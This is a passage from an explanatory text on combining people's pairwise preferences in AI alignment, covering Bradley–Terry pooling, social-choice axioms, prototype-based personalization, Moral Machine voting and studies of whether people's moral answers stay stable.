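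which is a Bradley–Terry model with utility ln(p₊/p₋). Pukdee and colleagues warn that the model may fail if developers produce the preferred reply by editing the rejected one, because the two are then no longer independent.

### Two groups, one set of weights

Suppose 60 per cent of renters care only about floor space and 40 per cent care only about quiet. Each renter's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with s = 0.1, and the analyst pools their answers.

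Half the comparisons have Δ = (0.2, 0.2), so the second flat is better on both features, and every renter picks it with probability 0.881. The other half have Δ = (0.2, −0.2), so the second flat is larger but noisier. The first group picks it 88.1 per cent of the time and the second group 11.9 per cent, which makes 57.6 per cent overall. A single pair of weights can match both shares exactly:

0.2(w₁ + w₂)/s = 2 and 0.2(w₁ − w₂)/s = 0.307.

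The solution is (0.58, 0.42) with s = 0.1. No renter has weights anywhere near these.

If the second kind of pair instead has Δ = (0.4, −0.1), the second flat is much larger and only slightly noisier. The first group picks it 98.2 per cent of the time and the second group 26.9 per cent, so the overall rate is 69.7 per cent. The fit is again exact, but the weights are different.

| Pairs compared | Weight on floor space | Weight on quiet |
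|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.2) and (0.2, −0.2) | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| (0.2, 0.2) and (0.4, −0.1) | 0.37 | 0.63 |

The same renters now seem to care more about quiet. Nearly all of the first group already prefers the larger flat, and the second group doesn't care about size, so making that flat even larger can hardly raise the share who choose it. The model therefore gives floor space little weight.

An analyst who collects all three kinds of pairs can detect the problem, because no single set of weights matches all three shares. The first set of weights predicts that 87 per cent will choose the second flat when Δ = (0.4, −0.1), but only 70 per cent do.

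Asking the same people twice is more informative. If each renter answers the question with Δ = (0.2, −0.2) twice, the two answers agree 79 per cent of the time. If every renter had the pooled weights, the answers would agree only 51 per cent of the time.

The analyst could also estimate each group's weights separately and average them, which gives (0.6, 0.4) for either choice of pairs. But this average gives every renter the same total weight. That is only a convention, because comparisons can't show who cares more.

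### Unanimous preferences that the estimate reverses

Social choice theory judges rules for combining people's rankings by the conditions, or axioms, that they satisfy. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, apply two of these conditions to linear utilities:

- Pareto optimality: if everyone prefers one option to another, the estimated utility should rank it higher.
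- Pairwise majority consistency: if some linear utility agrees with the majority on every pair, the estimate should produce the same ranking.

Their Theorem 3.1 shows that maximum likelihood for the Bradley–Terry model can violate both, even if the analyst has everyone's complete ranking. The theorem also covers most other methods that minimise a convex penalty for disagreeing with people's answers.

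A version of their example has two features, closeness to the centre and floor space, in arbitrary units. Flat A is at (2, 1), B at (1, 1) and C at (0, 0). Sixty per cent of renters have weights (1, 1) and rank the flats A, B, C. The rest dislike the centre and ignore floor space, so they have weights (−1, 0) and rank the flats C, B, A. Every comparison therefore splits 60–40. The best-fitting scores are evenly spaced at 0.54, 0.27 and 0, and the weights have to satisfy

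2w₁ + w₂ = 0.54 and w₁ + w₂ = 0.27.

The solution is (0.27, 0). It ignores floor space, although most renters want more of it and nobody wants less.

Now suppose each flat has a near-copy. The copy of C is a tiny amount e further from the centre and 2e larger. Both groups prefer it to C, since each gains e in utility. But the copies hardly change the fit, so the weights stay close to (0.27, 0) and the estimate ranks C above its copy. This also contradicts the majority's ranking, which comes from a linear utility. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, point out a correctable error in the original proof, which uses a wrong weight vector. Making the copy 2e larger is one way to avoid the error.

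If each item on a fixed list has its own score and people compare all pairs equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit satisfies Pareto optimality. This is because it ranks items by total wins, and an item that everyone prefers to another must win more often. The example violates Pareto optimality because two weights have to fit six flats.

As an alternative, Ge, Halpern and colleagues propose a rule called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. An option's Copeland score is the number of other options it beats by majority. The rule gives first place to the highest-scoring option that some linear utility can rank first without reversing any unanimous preference. It then fills the remaining places in order in the same way, using a linear program for each check. The rule satisfies both axioms, and an option that a majority ranks first always comes first.

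However, it requires knowing which option the majority prefers in each pair and whether that preference is unanimous. Ge, Halpern and colleagues suggest estimating this from a sample, or fitting weights to each person's answers first. They prove that every linear rule that uses only majority preferences violates Pareto optimality. Their guarantee covers only the options on the list.

A more flexible utility function doesn't solve the problem either. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) constructs violations of Pareto optimality for polynomial utilities of any fixed degree and for small neural networks. In the polynomial case, two-thirds of the voters care only about one feature and the rest only about another, so the result doesn't depend on anyone having negative weights. The construction needs more options as the degree rises, with 112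 needed for degree 10.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a linear fit satisfies Pareto optimality, even for options that nobody compared, if the pairs are chosen so that their difference vectors all have the same length and point in all directions equally often. Then each person's contribution to the loss depends only on the length of the estimated weight vector and its angle to that person's weights. If the estimate reversed a unanimous preference, turning it slightly towards the preferred direction would bring it closer to everyone's weights and reduce the total loss, so it could not have been the best fit. The result can fail if the lengths vary with direction, and it doesn't extend to majority consistency.

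These theorems show that violations are possible but not how often they occur. Violations do occur in real preference data that records each person's answers, where Nasipuri and colleagues compared Bradley–Terry fitting with their own linear method. Their method penalises violations directly and produced 16 per cent fewer. But unanimous preferences become rarer as the number of people grows, so Hollender and Kraiczy consider Pareto optimality more relevant when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and honesty.

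### Estimating several utilities at once

Estimating a separate utility for each person avoids pooling but requires many answers from each of them. *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reduces this number by assuming that each person's preferences are a weighted average of K prototypes. The analyst learns the prototypes from everyone's answers, so each person's own answers are needed only to estimate their K weights.

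Their theorem covers ideal points in D dimensions with an unknown distance, as in the model of Canal and colleagues. If N people answer m questions each, the excess loss is of order

√((D² + KD + KN)/(Nm)),

apart from logarithms. With 10,000 people, 100 dimensions and five prototypes, this is √(6/m). The corresponding bound without prototypes is about √(101/m), so for the same guarantee, each person would have to answer about 17 times as many questions. Once the number of people is at least of order D², the cost per person is of order K instead of D.

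Chen and colleagues tested their method, PAL, on comparisons of text summaries, where a majority preferred longer summaries and a minority shorter ones. A standard method that assumes everyone has the same preferences predicted 59 per cent of answers correctly. PAL predicted 93 per cent for people in the training data, and 92 per cent for new people after ten answers from each. This was an easy case, because the data contained two opposed groups and PAL used two prototypes. On a data set of real choices between images, a single prototype was enough to beat earlier methods. Chen and colleagues suspect that strict instructions to the raters had removed much of the disagreement. New people whose preferences aren't a mixture of the learned prototypes remain a problem.

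With only one answer per person, the analyst can't estimate anyone's utility but may still learn how preferences vary in the population. *Learning Preference Distributions From Pairwise Comparisons* (Tatli, Chen and Vinayak) shows that this works when answers are error-free and options differ in one dimension. For example, if 30 per cent of tasters have an ideal sweetness below the midpoint between one pair of options, and 50 per cent below the midpoint between a sweeter pair, then 20 per cent have an ideal between the two midpoints.

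In two or more dimensions, one answer per person isn't enough to determine how preferences are distributed across a population. Suppose half of one sample prefers the sweeter of two wines, and half of another sample prefers the more acidic of two others. The people who like sweetness may be the same ones who like acidity, or the two groups may not overlap at all. However many people answer, the analyst can't tell unless some of them answer both questions. To get an estimate anyway, Tatli and colleagues assume that similar preferences are about equally common, but the result then depends partly on that assumption.

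### Combining moral judgements

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) applies the same methods to moral decisions. It uses data from Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. The data contained 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people, an average of 14 each. The procedure fits a Thurstone model with linear utility to each person's answers, using features such as the number, age and health of the victims. It then combines these models into one, which it uses to decide new cases by a vote.

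They prove that the choice of voting rule hardly matters at this last stage, because in a single Thurstone model the option with the highest utility wins, or at least ties for first, under all the common rules. This is possible only because the combined model represents disagreement as random variation around one utility function. Among the three groups of wine tasters, majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no single Thurstone model can represent.

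One argument for combining judgements, which Noothigattu and colleagues cite from an earlier paper, is that individual moral mistakes cancel out. Ge, Halpern and colleagues object that people can also disagree because they have different values, in which case there may be no common truth for the average to approach. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) criticises the use of such data to test whether a system decides ethically, arguing that this treats survey answers as a proxy for moral facts.

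In a study of kidney exchange, Freedman and colleagues (2020) asked 289 online workers to compare eight types of patient. According to Noothigattu and colleagues, Freedman's group estimated a weight for each type from how often people preferred it, much like a Bradley–Terry strength. When several ways of matching donors to patients saved the same number of people, Freedman's group chose the one with the largest total weight.

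Noothigattu and colleagues object that if 90 per cent of people prefer a young patient to an old one, this does not make the young patient nine times as valuable. Treating strengths as values can change the decision. Suppose three types of patient have strengths 9, 3 and 1. One plan saves a patient of the first type and one of the third, while another saves two of the second type. Adding strengths favours the first plan, 10 to 6. Adding utilities, which are the logarithms of the strengths, makes the plans equal, since ln 9 + ln 1 = 2 ln 3. People compared only individual patients, so we can't infer from their answers which total they would endorse.

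### Do people repeat their own answers?

The kidney study described earlier, which repeated six choices in each of ten sessions, is *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* by Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024). They ran it twice over two weeks, with 30 people and then with 82. The second version showed the six choices twice per session and varied the order of the patients and their features to make the repetition harder to notice. Three of the six choices were meant to be controversial.

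| Second study | Uncontroversial choices | Controversial choices |
|---|---|---|
| Answers for the more popular patient | 99.2–99.7% | 53–72% |
| Answers that matched the person's own majority | 99.0–99.6% | 86–88% |
| Average response time | 7.5–7.8 seconds | 8.8–9.8 seconds |

In the most evenly split case, 53 per cent of answers favoured one patient, so two answers from different people would agree about half the time. People gave their own more common answer 86 per cent of the time, so two answers from the same person agreed at least about three-quarters of the time. Most of the variation in the pooled answers was therefore between people, but a single Bradley–Terry model would attribute all the variation to error.

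The variation within each person has two interpretations. The first is that people have stable utilities and make random errors. This fits the results for the six choices, since answers were nearly constant when one patient was clearly preferable, and people were less consistent on choices they found difficult or took longer over. A random utility model predicts such inconsistency when two options are nearly tied. If so, more answers will average out the errors, and a system that follows a person's majority answer will represent that person better than any single answer does.

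The second interpretation is that the person has no fixed utility to recover. Boerstler and colleagues give the example of a doctor who favours equal access to medical resources one day and the greatest number of treated patients the next, although nothing relevant has changed. They say we would not know which policy the doctor really prefers, "if either". They also found that models fitted to the same person's answers from different sessions made significantly different predictions, which suggests that people may change how they decide. If so, averaging over sessions may give weights that the person did not hold in any session, just as pooling two groups of renters may give weights that neither group holds.

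The evidence doesn't settle whether inconsistent answers come from independent errors or from moods and changing values. Sixty answers per session determine a person's weights only roughly, so fitted models would differ somewhat even if the weights never changed. The timing of inconsistent answers is a better test. Two answers to the same question should agree as often within a session as a week apart if errors are independent, but more often within a session if moods or changing values are responsible. Even a constant rate of agreement would not prove that a stable utility exists, because a person with no settled view could also choose one patient 86 per cent of the time.

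The two interpretations also lead to different ways of collecting data. Independent errors call for more answers, while changing preferences call for answers spread over time. In simulations, Keswani and colleagues found that changing preferences can also remove the advantage of active questioning.
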